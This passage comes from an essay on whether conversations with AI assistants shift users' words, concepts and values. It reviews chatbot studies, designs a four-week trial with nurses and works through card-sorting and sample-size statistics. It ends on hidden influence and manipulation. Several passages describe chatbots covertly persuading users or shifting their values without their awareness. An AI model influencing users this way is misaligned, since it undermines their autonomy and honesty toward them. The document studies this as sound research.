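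Teng and colleagues checked for drift by separating the high and low ratings from the unrelated chats. Neither changed significantly within the session. Over the next two weeks, the high ratings fell (p = 0.005), while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same. This narrowed the gap between them, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing stronger. The lasting effect is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

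They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because participants rated the persuasive and unrelated chats as equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since a person can like a chatbot and still notice that it is arguing for something.

Neutral conversations shifted values in one study and had no effect in the other, but these results do not necessarily conflict because the conversations were neutral in different ways. Teng and colleagues used a chat about cats, which had nothing to do with the scenario. They did not test an equivalent of the thinking partner, such as a chatbot that discussed the manager and his relative without taking a side.

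The two studies' results on duration are also hard to compare. Teng and colleagues asked about the same eight scenarios each time, so people could remember the chatbot's arguments or their own earlier answers. The third questionnaire in *Deflecting the Value Compass* was a harder test because it had new portraits and followed a new dilemma. Even in Hong Kong, the changes did not spread far, since participants' ratings of how severely each wrongdoer should be punished changed little and inconsistently. An assistant could therefore leave Ruth with a lasting view that refusing an extra shift isn't selfish, while her general priorities return to normal by the next morning.

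## What a four-week trial of ChatGPT use measured and left out

Most of the chatbot experiments described so far involved a single session, whereas Ruth talked with her assistant for six weeks. Researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied repeated use by asking people to chat with ChatGPT every day for 28 days. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed the results for 981 people, mainly to find out whether the chats affected their loneliness and dependence on the chatbot.

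### Nine versions of a daily chat

The researchers gave each participant a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o and randomly assigned them one of three versions. One version used text and the other two used voice. The researchers instructed one voice version to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating" and the other to be "formal, composed, and efficient". The instructions affected the content of the replies as well as their tone, so a difference between text and voice in this trial could come from either.

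The researchers also randomly assigned the kind of topic participants discussed. A third of the participants chose their own topics. Another third received a personal prompt each day, such as "Help me reflect on what I am most grateful for in my life". The rest received non-personal prompts, such as "Let's discuss how historical events shaped modern technology". Combining the three kinds of topic with the three versions made nine groups. Everyone had to chat for at least five minutes a day, and those who completed the study earned $100.

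Weekly surveys measured four outcomes. Participants rated statements about loneliness, such as "I lack companionship", and counted the friends and relatives they had been in touch with or could turn to. They also rated their emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it, such as losing sleep over it or trying and failing to cut down. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so any effect of that week became part of the baseline.

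This table gives the differences that Fang and colleagues estimated at the end of the trial, in points on each scale. The estimates adjust for people's first scores, age, gender and daily minutes of use:

| Comparison | Loneliness (1–4) | Social contact (0–5) | Dependence (1–5) | Problematic use (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | +0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
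| Personal prompts, compared with own topics | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
| Non-personal prompts, compared with own topics | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Each standard deviation of extra daily use | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.11 | +0.04 |

The differences between the assigned groups were tiny. In the largest, participants assigned the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence than those assigned text, or about 0.16 standard deviations. The average participant reported little dependence to begin with, scoring 1.45 on a scale that starts at 1.

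The evidence for these differences is weaker than the published p-values suggest. The regression table lists 981 observations, but its 4,896 degrees of freedom imply 4,905 rows of data, or five for each participant. If the analysis counted everyone's final score five times, its standard errors are too small by a factor of about 2.2, the square root of 5. Correcting for this would leave the engaging voice's effect on dependence significant (p ≈ 0.01) and its effect on problematic use borderline. No other effect of an assigned version or topic would be significant.

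Fang and colleagues also analyzed all the weekly scores together and found no significant effect of version or topic on any of the four outcomes. However, this analysis averages over the whole month, so it would understate a difference that emerged only near the end.

### Assigned versions and chosen minutes

The last row of the table shows that people who used ChatGPT for longer ended up lonelier, less sociable and more dependent. This doesn't establish that longer use caused these outcomes, because participants chose how long to chat. Their daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28, with a mean of 5.3. In a companion analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) found that people with less social contact at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (r = −0.09).

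The researchers adjusted for people's initial scores, but that can't account for events during the month. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more and also feel lonelier, without the chats causing the loneliness. Comparisons between ChatGPT versions or conversation topics don't have this problem, because the researchers had already assigned those at random. To measure the effect of longer use, they would also have to randomly assign how long each person used ChatGPT.

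Adjusting for minutes can also distort the comparison between versions, because the version affected how long people chatted. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Suppose keen users chat for 6 minutes by text and everyone else for 3, and the engaging voice adds 3 minutes for everybody. Among people who chat for 6 minutes, the text users are the keen ones and the voice users are the less keen ones. If keen users become more dependent than others and the version makes no difference, text will still seem to cause more dependence after the adjustment.

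Fang and colleagues found a difference in that direction. Comparing whole groups, however long their members chatted, would avoid the problem.

The minutes are also estimates. Phang and colleagues calculated them from the gaps between messages and counted any gap of more than a minute as 15 seconds. Three minutes spent typing a long message would therefore count as 15 seconds.

### Who stayed for four weeks

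The final analysis in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) included only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded 644 people for missing daily tasks, 535 for missing the first or last survey and 101 for using the chatbot too little. Most of the others left out had missed weekly surveys, withdrawn or had duplicate entries.

The final groups were similar in size, with 109 people on average and 99 in the smallest, so dropout was not much higher for any one version or topic. But different kinds of people may have left each group, and another outcome from the trial suggests that they did.

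Shi and colleagues report whether participants would choose an AI for talking about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a person. With personal prompts, the share who would choose an AI rose from 31.6% to 43.2%, and the share who would choose a person fell from 82.6% to 72.3%. Among people who picked their own topics, the share choosing an AI rose from 24.9% to 34.4%. With non-personal prompts, the share choosing an AI barely changed, from 20.2% to 19.0%.

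This is the trial's clearest effect of an assigned condition. But the personal and non-personal prompt groups already differed by 11 points in the first survey, and differences that large between the three topic groups would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. People who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have quit when they had to do it every day, which would have removed them from both the first and last figures for the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's first answers, but those who stayed may also have been easier to persuade.

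Changing whom Ruth confides in could affect how she sees her exhaustion, whatever the assistant tells her. A colleague from the ward, for example, would probably mention the rota.

### What the stored conversations could show

None of the trial's outcomes measured how participants categorized problems or which considerations came to mind. A participant could have blamed her loneliness on night shifts at the start of the month and on her own social skills by the end, yet had the same loneliness score every week.

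The researchers analysed the 31,857 conversations they collected. Phang and colleagues used language models to label emotional cues, such as a user sharing a problem or seeking support, and to sort the conversations into 15 topics. Fang and colleagues also counted words associated with self-disclosure. These analyses describe what happened during the chats, and the topics are the researchers' categories, not the participants' own.

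One of Fang and colleagues' results is close to Ruth's case. On average, about 27% of ChatGPT's messages in the text version reminded users to look after their mental and emotional health, a higher rate than in either voice version. The researchers classed these reminders as prosocial, and many users may have found them helpful. But frequent reminders also emphasise what people can do for themselves over what an employer could change.

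The stored text could show whether users took up this emphasis. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, they could test whether people in the text group came to mention self-care more often than people in the voice groups. They would have to account for differences between how people type and how they talk.

The prompts would also allow a yoked comparison. On the seventh day, everyone with non-personal prompts discussed whether to confront a neighbour who was noisy at night. Researchers could code whether ChatGPT treated this as a communication problem, a breach of the rules or a threat to the user's sleep. They could then check whether each user's later messages matched the framing in their own conversation more closely than the framing in someone else's.

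Changes over the month would be harder to detect. Participants given prompts had to start by repeating the prompt, so only the group that chose its own topics shows what people brought up first. The prompts also changed every day, so someone who discussed a film plot on the first day and gardening on the last would have used different words even if ChatGPT had no influence on them.

Like other chat logs, the conversations don't show how participants talked elsewhere or before the trial, or how they would have classified a case they never discussed. A participant who stops mentioning her job may have stopped thinking about it, or she may have described it to ChatGPT in the first week and seen no need to repeat herself.

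### Word games and a six-month survey

Unlike the ChatGPT trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* had a control group without a chatbot. It randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games for at least ten minutes a day. *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being* (2025) followed a much larger group, 3,533 Japanese adults, but left them to use ChatGPT as they liked:

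| | ChatGPT trial | Replika trial | Japanese cohort |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 981 analysed of 2,539 enrolled | 155 analysed of 183 enrolled | 3,533 |
| Length | 28 days | 21 days | Six months |
| What the researchers assigned | Version of ChatGPT and kind of topic | Replika or word games | Nothing |
| Main outcomes | Loneliness, social contact, dependence, problematic use | Loneliness, social health, desire for company, perceived effect on relationships | Well-being and loneliness |
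| Main finding | Tiny differences between versions, and worse scores among heavier users | No significant effect on loneliness or social health | Seeking advice went with loneliness at a single point in time, but not with changes over six months |

The Replika trial may have been too small to detect a modest effect on loneliness. After one week, it found that people in the chatbot group wanted company and support more than the word-game players did (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale). It also found a difference after two weeks, but not after three.

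People who saw Replika as more humanlike also said it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52). The researchers see this as key to how chatbots influence social life. But the study didn't vary how humanlike Replika seemed, so the correlation can't establish that this perception caused the effect. The word-game players showed a weaker version of the same pattern (0.33), which may mean that some people simply give higher ratings to everything.

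The Replika trial also collected better material for studying concepts than the much larger ChatGPT trial. A researcher interviewed every participant on the first and last days and asked, among other things, what they would do or had done to improve their social life. This is an open question about remedies, like the one about crime in Addison, and people answered it away from the chatbot. None of the study's seven hypotheses concerned the interviews, but coders who did not know who had used Replika could check whether its users changed the kinds of remedy they proposed more than the word-game players did.

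The Japanese cohort is better suited to studying ordinary use, but it can't show what caused what. Loneliness was linked to asking ChatGPT for advice when the researchers compared different people at one time, but not when they tracked changes over time. They suggest that the effects may be short-term. Another possible explanation is that lonely people have fewer friends to ask. Programming with ChatGPT was associated with falling well-being over the six months, but stressful jobs could explain this.

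### Longer studies of beliefs and wording

A few recent studies lasting several weeks examined what people believed or wrote. The eight-week experiment with covert persuasion measured political views, and Teng and colleagues measured what remained two weeks after one session.

*Talk2AI* provides more data for studying shifts in categories. 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations about climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation. After each one, they rated how much it had changed their opinion and wrote at least 50 words about their current thinking. Their first message also had to be at least 50 words, so it records how they described the topic before the model replied. These texts could show, for example, that someone blamed maths anxiety on bad teaching in the first week and on negative thoughts in the fourth, even if they reported no change of opinion.

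The conversations are public, and the researchers randomly assigned each person one of four models, so others could test whether people's descriptions came to resemble their own model's more than the other three models'. But the trial had no group without AI, and the final data include only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered. The sessions were also closer to debates than to Ruth's evenings. The website encouraged people to challenge the model, which had hidden instructions to point out fallacies and never let users change the subject.

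*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) tracked people's behaviour in conversations with an AI over a month. Their rate of agreement with the AI rose from 23.0% to 28.5%, while their rate of independent thinking stayed at about 7%. The researchers take this as a sign of growing reliance. But people might also have agreed more because the AI made better arguments, and we can't tell from their behaviour in the chats which explanation is right.

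### The assistant changes too

In a long trial, the assistant may come to behave differently for two people in the same group. Phang and colleagues left ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions on, so its replies could depend on what each participant had told it earlier. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) argue that users of such systems respond partly to a version of the chatbot that they helped to create. They consider a person's chatbot at the 500th interaction meaningfully different from the one at the tenth.

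Suppose Ruth and another nurse both mention exhaustion and short-handed nights in their first week. Ruth's assistant saves a note that she has burnout, and the other nurse's saves a note that her ward is understaffed. By the fourth week, Ruth's assistant asks about recovery and the other about the rota. A trial would still count both women as having received the same treatment.

With random assignment, researchers could still estimate the average effect of giving people an assistant with memory. But that average could hide opposite effects if staffing came to mind less readily for Ruth and more readily for the other nurse. The conversations would not easily explain the difference, because each woman's words influenced the notes, which influenced the replies. Phang and colleagues suggest that a future trial could either require all participants to personalise the chatbot or forbid them to.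 Forbidding personalisation would make the treatment more uniform but less like ordinary use.

Companies can also update a model without telling users. If everyone starts a trial on the same day, an update in the third week reaches all the groups at once, so comparing them is still fair. But if users' language changes that week, the cause could be the new model or the three weeks of use. If people start on different dates, one may get the new model on day 5 and another on day 25, so they don't receive the same treatment. Researchers could prevent these problems by keeping the same model for the whole trial, although most users may have moved on to a newer one by the time the results are published.

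## What the methods share, where they differ, and how to combine them in one test

None of the studies described so far tested all the parts of Ruth's story together. This table compares one study for each of the seven methods:

| Study | What the researchers measured | Source of the influence | Random assignment | Transfer items | Longest delay before a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and colleagues, picture game | Choice between synonyms | Scripted chatbot | Yes | New pictures, same pairs of words | Three minutes |
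| Ji and colleagues | Descriptions of shapes | Another person | No | Yes | None, same session |
| Blevins | Nouns and function words | ChatGPT | No | No | None, next message |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011 | Proposed remedies for crime | Written report | Yes | No | A few minutes |
| *Hey Google, What is in the News?* | Issues people listed as important | Google Assistant, Facebook or a news site | No | No | None, use continued |
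| *Deflecting the Value Compass* | Value priorities and wording of advice | ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini | Yes | A new dilemma | One task later |
| Fang and colleagues | Loneliness, social contact, dependence, problematic use | ChatGPT | Yes, between versions and topics | No | None, last survey at the end of the trial |

All seven methods compare what people said with an estimate of what they would have said otherwise. Four use random assignment to get this estimate. The other three use weaker comparisons, such as a player's own earlier descriptions or the answers of people who had chosen a different news channel.

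None of these researchers tested people a day or more after the influence ended. Other researchers waited between a day and a month, but they measured values, moral judgements, attitudes or how important people considered issues to be.

The biggest gap is that none of the seven studies had people talk to a randomly assigned assistant and then categorise cases they had never discussed with it. Ji and colleagues and Thibodeau and Boroditsky came closest to measuring categories, but the former used a human partner and the latter a written report. The studies that randomly assigned people to AI systems measured synonyms, values or loneliness.

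### Two assistants for work and one for cooking

To fill this gap, researchers could recruit nurses who feel exhausted by their jobs, at most one from each ward so that they don't pass advice to each other. For four weeks, each nurse would talk several evenings a week with one of three assistants, chosen at random. One would treat problems at work as matters of resilience, another would treat them as matters of staffing, and the third would help with something unrelated, such as cooking. All three would run on the same model, which the researchers would not update during the trial.

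The two work assistants need to be equally accurate. If one gave worse advice, nurses might reject its view of the problem for that reason alone. Both could draw on the same file of checked facts about sleep, recovery, rotas and safe staffing, and both would answer direct questions fully. For example, if Ruth asked the resilience assistant about the legal limits on her shifts, it would give her the correct rules.

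The assistants would differ in what they raised unprompted. When Ruth said she was dreading Thursday night, one would ask how she winds down after a shift, and the other would ask how many nurses would be on duty. Specialists in occupational health could rate a sample of replies for accuracy and usefulness.

Over four weeks, the two assistants might grow more alike, because chatbots tend to pick up their users' wording, as Blevins found. If Ruth keeps bringing up the rota, the resilience assistant may start talking about it too. Researchers should check for this in a pilot and adjust the instructions before the trial. During the trial, they should keep conversations that drifted. Drift depends partly on the user, so dropping those conversations would remove the people who cared most about staffing from one group only.

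Suppose that after four weeks, 40% of the resilience group and 60% of the staffing group say that an exhausted stranger's workplace needs more staff. The assistants created a 20-point difference, but the two percentages don't show which assistant changed people's thinking. If 58% of the cooking group say the same, most of the difference came from the resilience assistant.

The cooking group also shows what changes with time and practice. In *Tailored to you*, several effects grew from session to session by about the same amount whichever version of the chatbot people used. If the researchers had tested only a personalised chatbot, they could have mistaken those changes for effects of personalisation. However, the cooking group uses AI too, so measuring the effect of using an assistant at all would require a fourth group without one.

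Ruth chose to talk to an assistant about her exhaustion, but some of these nurses would never have done so, which could affect the results. Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute chat with one or the other. People rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had asked for the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had asked for a person. Researchers testing the nurses could record each nurse's preference at the start and check whether the effects were larger among those who wanted an assistant.

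Some participants will be in real distress. All three assistants should direct people to urgent help when they need it, and the researchers should explain both approaches to everyone at the end.

### Four measures without the AI

The nurses would take the same kinds of test before the four weeks, just after them and a month later. They would work on a page with no assistant and with pasting disabled, as people did when writing advice in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. The open tasks should come first and the rating scale last, because a question about staffing levels would remind everyone of staffing.

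The nurses would begin by writing free descriptions, first of their own past month at work and then of a stranger they had never discussed with the assistant, such as the teacher with 36 pupils in every class. For each, they would explain what had gone wrong and what might help. Coders would record the main cause each nurse gave and whether the remedies would change the workplace or the person.

The stranger also helps separate a change in Ruth's categories from a change in her life. If the resilience assistant helps her sleep, she could stop mentioning the short-handed nights because they trouble her less. That might be a welcome change, but it wouldn't mean she categorises exhaustion differently. Her answers about the teacher are less open to this confusion, because the size of the teacher's classes doesn't depend on how well Ruth sleeps.

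The nurses would then sort cards describing other exhausted workers into groups of their own choosing. This would test their categories without requiring them to repeat or avoid any particular word.

Next, the nurses would list, in order of importance, up to five things a colleague should consider before cutting her hours, then divide 100 points among them. *Hey Google, What is in the News?* used a similar list of five ranked answers in people's own words. Researchers could calculate the share of points given to workplace considerations, such as who would cover the missing shifts. This would measure salience because nobody would have suggested considerations to the nurses.

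Finally, the nurses would rate the three hospital policies from Ruth's questionnaire. These ratings would show whether an ordinary attitude survey could have detected whatever the other tasks found.

### Comparing two sortings

For the sorting task, researchers could write cases that combine a problem at work with a personal difficulty. Here is a set of six:

| Worker | Problem at work | Personal difficulty |
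|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Too few staff | Sleeps badly |
| Cook | Too few staff | Can't say no |
| Bus driver | Shifts change at short notice | Sleeps badly |
| Cashier | Shifts change at short notice | Can't say no |
| Carer | No proper breaks | Sleeps badly |
| Security guard | No proper breaks | Can't say no |

Sorting by workplace problem and sorting by personal difficulty are both valid. The first would produce three pairs, including the teacher and the cook. The second would put the teacher, the driver and the carer in one group and the other three in another.

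In March, Ruth puts the teacher and the cook in a group she labels "not enough people", and the other four in a group labelled "bad hours". To measure how close this is to sorting by workplace problem, researchers can look at every possible pair of cards. Six cards make 15 pairs. *Unifying Information-Theoretic and Pair-Counting Clustering Similarity* (2025) sets out the four numbers they need:

- A is the number of pairs that Ruth put together. Her group of two contains 1 pair and her group of four contains 6, so A = 7.
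- B is the number of pairs that share a workplace problem, which is 3.
- T is the number of pairs that are together in both sortings. Ruth kept all three workplace pairs together, so T = 3.
- M is the total number of pairs, which is 15.

The simplest score, the Rand index, is the share of pairs on which the two sortings agree. Here, 3 pairs are grouped together in both sortings and 8 are separated in both, so the score is 11 / 15, or 0.73.

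That looks high, but two unrelated sortings can also agree on many pairs. As *Adjusted Concordance Index* (2015) explains, the Rand index depends heavily on the number and size of the groups. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

adjusted Rand index = (T − AB/M) / ((A + B)/2 − AB/M)

AB/M is the average value T would have if someone shuffled the cards at random while keeping each group's size unchanged. Here it is 7 × 3 / 15 = 1.4, so Ruth's score is (3 − 1.4) / (5 − 1.4) = 0.44. A score of 1 means the sortings are identical, 0 means they agree as often as expected by chance, and a negative score means they agree less often than that.

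If Ruth sorted the same cards in May, she might put the teacher and the driver under "need better sleep" and the other four under "need to stand up for themselves". Only one workplace pair, the carer and the guard, would still be together. T would fall to 1, and her score would be (1 − 1.4) / (5 − 1.4) = −0.11. The unadjusted index would be 0.47, but chance gives an average of 0.52 with groups of these sizes, so 0.47 would not be evidence that she still sorted partly by workplace.

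The researchers can compare her sortings with the grouping by personal difficulty in the same way. For this grouping, B is 6, and her score rises from −0.22 in March to 0.32 in May. The workplace score minus the personal score falls from about 0.7 to about −0.4. A trial could use this difference as its measure of categorisation.

With six cards, moving one card changes the score a lot. A better set would have 24 cards, with each combination of four workplace problems and three personal difficulties used twice. *Perceiving individuality in harpsichord performance* reports a similar task in which 40 listeners grouped 24 recorded excerpts by who they thought was playing. The researchers scored each listener's groups against the correct ones. All but one listener scored above zero, but only 26 scored significantly better than chance. Scores from 24 cards can therefore help compare groups of people,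 but one person's score remains uncertain.

Participants also need sorting rules, since someone who puts every card in one pile always scores zero. In *Category systems for real-world scenes*, people sorted 80 images into three to ten groups of at least two images each, then labelled the groups. They took about 30 minutes. At that pace, 24 cards would take about nine minutes, though reading a short case takes longer than looking at a picture.

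If even that proved too tiring, each nurse could sort a random selection of the cards. *Card Sorting with Fewer Cards and the Same Mental Models?* (2025) tested this with 160 people and found that random subsets containing 60% of the cards gave similar results to the full set. However, the study needed 25 to 35 people for stable results, because it measured how often people in general put two cards together. With fewer cards, each nurse's own score would be less precise.

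The labels would help explain unexpected sortings. A nurse might group the workers by pay, or by whether they deal with the public, and score near zero on both comparisons. Someone who sorted the cards carelessly could get the same score, but the labels would distinguish the two.

### How many nurses

A reasonable aim would be to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups. That is smaller than the immediate shift in values after one conversation, but larger than most of the changes in priorities and concepts that health researchers detect.

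Walters, Jacques and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment*, give the standard formula for comparing two groups:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.842)² / d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For d = 0.2, the formula gives about 393 people per group. Because d is squared, detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people.

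Testing everyone before the trial reduces the number of people needed. Nurses who sort mostly by workplace in March will tend to do so in May, so the first score predicts part of the second and leaves less unexplained variation. If the correlation between the two scores is ρ, adjusting for the first score multiplies the required sample size by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.7, the researchers need 0.51 × 393, or about 200 people per group.

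Subtracting each person's first score from their second is less efficient. It multiplies the required sample size by 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two scores. This factor is 0.6 when ρ is 0.7 and 1 when ρ is 0.5, so at 0.5 subtraction doesn't reduce the sample size.

A correlation of 0.7 may also be too optimistic. Walters and colleagues calculated 464 correlations between first and later scores in 20 medical trials that used patients' own reports. The average was 0.50, and correlations tended to be lower when the tests were further apart. Nobody knows the correlation for the card-sorting task over the about eight weeks between the first and last tests, so the researchers would need a pilot study to estimate it.

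They also need to recruit extra people to allow for dropout. A quarter is a common allowance, but the final analysis by Fang and colleagues included only 39% of the people who had enrolled. This table gives approximate numbers per group for each assumption:

| Correlation with first score | Needed for the final analysis | Recruited if a quarter drop out | Recruited if only 39% remain |
|---|---|---|---|
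| First score not used | 393 | 524 | 1,017 |
| 0.7 | 200 | 267 | 518 |
| 0.5 | 295 | 393 | 763 |

With three groups, the total is about 800 people under the favourable assumptions and about 2,300 under the pessimistic ones.

The researchers could keep more people by inviting everyone to the later tests, including those who had stopped talking to their assistant. Fang and colleagues excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row. In a trial about concepts, that rule could remove nurses who quit because they disliked hearing about resilience, which would make the resilience group look more persuaded than it was.

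### What could produce a false result

Participants might guess what the researchers are looking for and try to provide it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, the researchers told people that the study was about giving advice and assessing language models, and explained its real purpose afterwards. Those running the nurse trial could tell the nurses that it is about how useful assistants are in everyday life, which is true but incomplete. At the end of the last test, they could ask each nurse what the trial seemed to be about. Asking earlier would alert the nurses before the final test.

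Taking the same test three times can also change the answers. A nurse might remember her earlier groups and repeat them to be consistent, or find a neater way to sort the cards the second time. The researchers could write three matching sets of 24 cases and vary which set each person received first, as *Deflecting the Value Compass* did with its value questionnaires. Every set would combine the same workplace problems and personal difficulties, so the scores would be comparable even though no card appeared twice.

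Even with new cards, the first test could influence the conversations. After reading 24 stories about overworked people, a nurse might ask her assistant about staffing when she otherwise wouldn't have. All three groups would take the test, but it might affect them differently, because only two of them would discuss work afterward. To check for this, the researchers could skip the first test for some nurses, chosen at random, and see whether the assistants affected them in the same way as the nurses who took it. But the nurses who skipped it would have no first score to adjust for, so the trial would need more people.

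Coding thousands of descriptions by hand is slow, so researchers may want to use a language model. But the model might categorise problems the same way the assistants do. Suppose half the nurses in each work group blame staffing for the teacher's exhaustion. The word "burnout" appears in 60% of the resilience group's descriptions and 20% of the staffing group's, whatever cause they give. Suppose also that when a description blames staffing but contains "burnout", the model wrongly codes it as a personal problem a quarter of the time. The coded data would then put the share blaming staffing at 42.5% in the resilience group and 47.5% in the staffing group, a 5-point difference caused entirely by coding errors.

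A language model may also draw finer or broader distinctions than people do. *Card Sorting Simulator* (2025) found that when GPT-4o imitated people's card sorting, its categories tended to be too general or too specific compared with those of real participants. The nurses should therefore do their own sorting, and human coders who don't know which assistant a nurse used should read at least a random sample of the descriptions. The researchers need to check both that the model agrees with these coders most of the time and that its errors don't favour one group.

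The researchers could also hide the assistants' characteristic words from all coders, human and automated. If they replaced "burnout", "worn out" and "drained" with "exhausted", a coder would have to rely on the causes and remedies the nurse described. They could count the original words separately.

A trial with many measures will often produce a significant result by chance. Four measures, two later tests and three comparisons between groups make 24 results. If none of the assistants had any effect and the results were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 71%. The researchers should therefore choose one main result in advance, such as the difference in sorting scores between the two work groups just after the four weeks.

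For the remaining results, they could use the Holm correction, as *Deflecting the Value Compass* did. With three results, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017. If it is, the next has to be below 0.05 / 2, or 0.025, and if that passes too, the last has to be below 0.05. Suppose the p-values are 0.010, 0.030 and 0.040. The first passes, but the second is above 0.025, so the researchers stop there and count only the first as significant.

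Learning can also look like a shift in categories. *3D Object-Based Card-Sorting* describes studies that had chemistry students sort problems and compared their groupings with those of novices and experts. Novices tend to rely on surface features such as terminology, while experts look for the underlying concepts. If the staffing assistant taught nurses how understaffing causes exhaustion, they might sort the cards differently because they understood the cases better.

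The researchers could reduce this problem by giving everyone the same short briefing on resilience and staffing before the first test. A quiz after the rating scale would show whether one group had learned more facts during the trial. If the groups' quiz scores were similar but their sortings differed, factual knowledge probably would not explain the difference.

If one group scored higher on the quiz, statistical adjustment would not fully solve the problem, because the assistant would have affected both knowledge and sorting, and the nurses who learned most might already have been the most interested in the topic. Learning is also not always separate from recategorising. A nurse who discovers that short-staffed wards have more sick leave has a good reason to see exhaustion as a staffing problem, and this matters when judging whether a shift is objectionable.

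The nurses could still use other assistants outside the trial. Someone in the cooking group could ask ChatGPT about her exhaustion, and someone in the staffing group could hear about resilience from it. This would make the groups more alike and the effects look smaller. The researchers could ask about such use at the end, but they should still compare everyone by their original group, because people who consulted another assistant may have been less convinced by the one in the trial.

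### Telling a new word from a new concept

The clearest comparison is between the two work groups, because both spent four weeks discussing exhaustion with an AI. This table shows how to read the main patterns:

| What differs between the two work groups | What stays the same | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| The assistants' characteristic words in free descriptions | Sorting of new cases, and the causes and remedies people give for strangers | Word copying |
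| Sorting of new cases, and the causes and remedies people give for strangers | Possibly the words and the policy ratings | Conceptual shift |
| The points people give to each consideration | Sorting of new cases | Change in salience |
| Policy ratings | Everything else | Change in attitude |
| Nothing | Everything, with precise estimates | Neither word copying nor a conceptual shift large enough for the trial to detect |

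If the conversations changed users' concepts, each work group should move towards its own assistant's way of dividing up cases, or at least one should move while the cooking group does not. If both work groups came to sort by personal difficulty more than the cooking group did, the cause might be four weeks of talking about themselves. The two assistants' different categories could not explain a change that both groups shared.

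Evidence of a shift is also stronger when both the sorting and the descriptions of strangers show it than when only one does. If Ruth sorts the cards by personal difficulty but still says that the teacher needs smaller classes, she may have found personal difficulty a convenient way to arrange them. If she recommends resilience training for the teacher but sorts by workplace, she may be repeating advice she remembers.

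If nurses who adopt "burnout" also sort the cards differently, the word may have helped change their categories, just as nonsense labels affected sorting in Suffill and colleagues' experiments. This trial could not separate the effect of the words from the effect of the way of seeing the problem, because each assistant would supply both.

A p-value above 0.05 would not be enough for the researchers to conclude that neither change happened. With 200 people per group and a correlation of 0.7, the margin of error would be about ±0.14 standard deviations. An estimate of 0.03 would have a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.17, which rules out an effect of 0.2. An estimate of 0.10 would have an interval from −0.04 to 0.24, so an effect of 0.2 would remain possible.

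The test a month later shows how long each change lasts. If a difference in sorting appears after four weeks and then disappears, that would show that the assistant's categories carried over to other tasks for a while. People might also stop using the assistant's words but still sort differently, for example if nurses stop saying "burnout" to avoid sounding like a chatbot.

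## When a change in someone's concepts counts as undue influence

The trial with the nurses could show that an assistant had changed how people sort problems, but not that the change wronged anyone, because learning also changes people's concepts. A medical student who sees only "a rash" in September and can tell eczema from psoriasis by June has acquired new categories, as her teachers intended.

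The philosopher Miranda Fricker discusses a more striking case in her book *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). Carmita Wood worked in a physics department at Cornell University, where a distinguished professor repeatedly groped her. She asked for a transfer and quit when she did not get one. When she applied for unemployment benefit in the mid-1970s, she had to explain why she had left and wrote "personal reasons". Her claim failed. Wood then met a group of women at Cornell who had similar stories. They decided to speak out but found they had no name for what had happened to them. After trying several, they chose "sexual harassment".

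Fricker calls Wood's situation before that meeting a hermeneutical injustice. A gap in shared concepts kept Wood from making sense of her own experience, and the gap existed partly because women had had little say in shaping those concepts. The professor had the same gap in his concepts, but it didn't harm him.

Wood's vocabulary changed, and so did the way she categorised her experience. What she had called "personal reasons" became a wrong that her employer should have prevented. Other people supplied the new category, and it made older ones such as "flirting" look inadequate. Anyone who objects to Ruth's change only because an outside source altered her words and categories would have to object to Wood's as well.

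The direction of the change doesn't show whether the influence was undue either. Wood stopped seeing a workplace problem as a personal one, while Ruth did the reverse, but some exhaustion does have a personal cause. A standard for undue influence has to be based on something else, such as how the influence worked, what the person would think of it, where a fair discussion would have led, or what the person can still do afterwards.

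### Influence that someone hides

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. A persuader offers reasons or incentives openly. Coercion leaves the victim only one acceptable option, but the victim still understands what is happening and can explain it later. A manipulated person doesn't know about the influence, so she can't take it into account when she decides.

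They illustrate this with a woman who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In one version, her friends put the finest martinis in front of her. She may give in, but she knows they are tempting her and can resist. In another, her friends know she worries about her weight, so they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She stays sober, which she agrees is the better choice. Susser and colleagues count only the second version as manipulation, because only in that version do her friends steer her decision without her knowledge. By the same reasoning, someone could use an assistant to manipulate Ruth even if everything it told her about resilience was true and she ended up better off.

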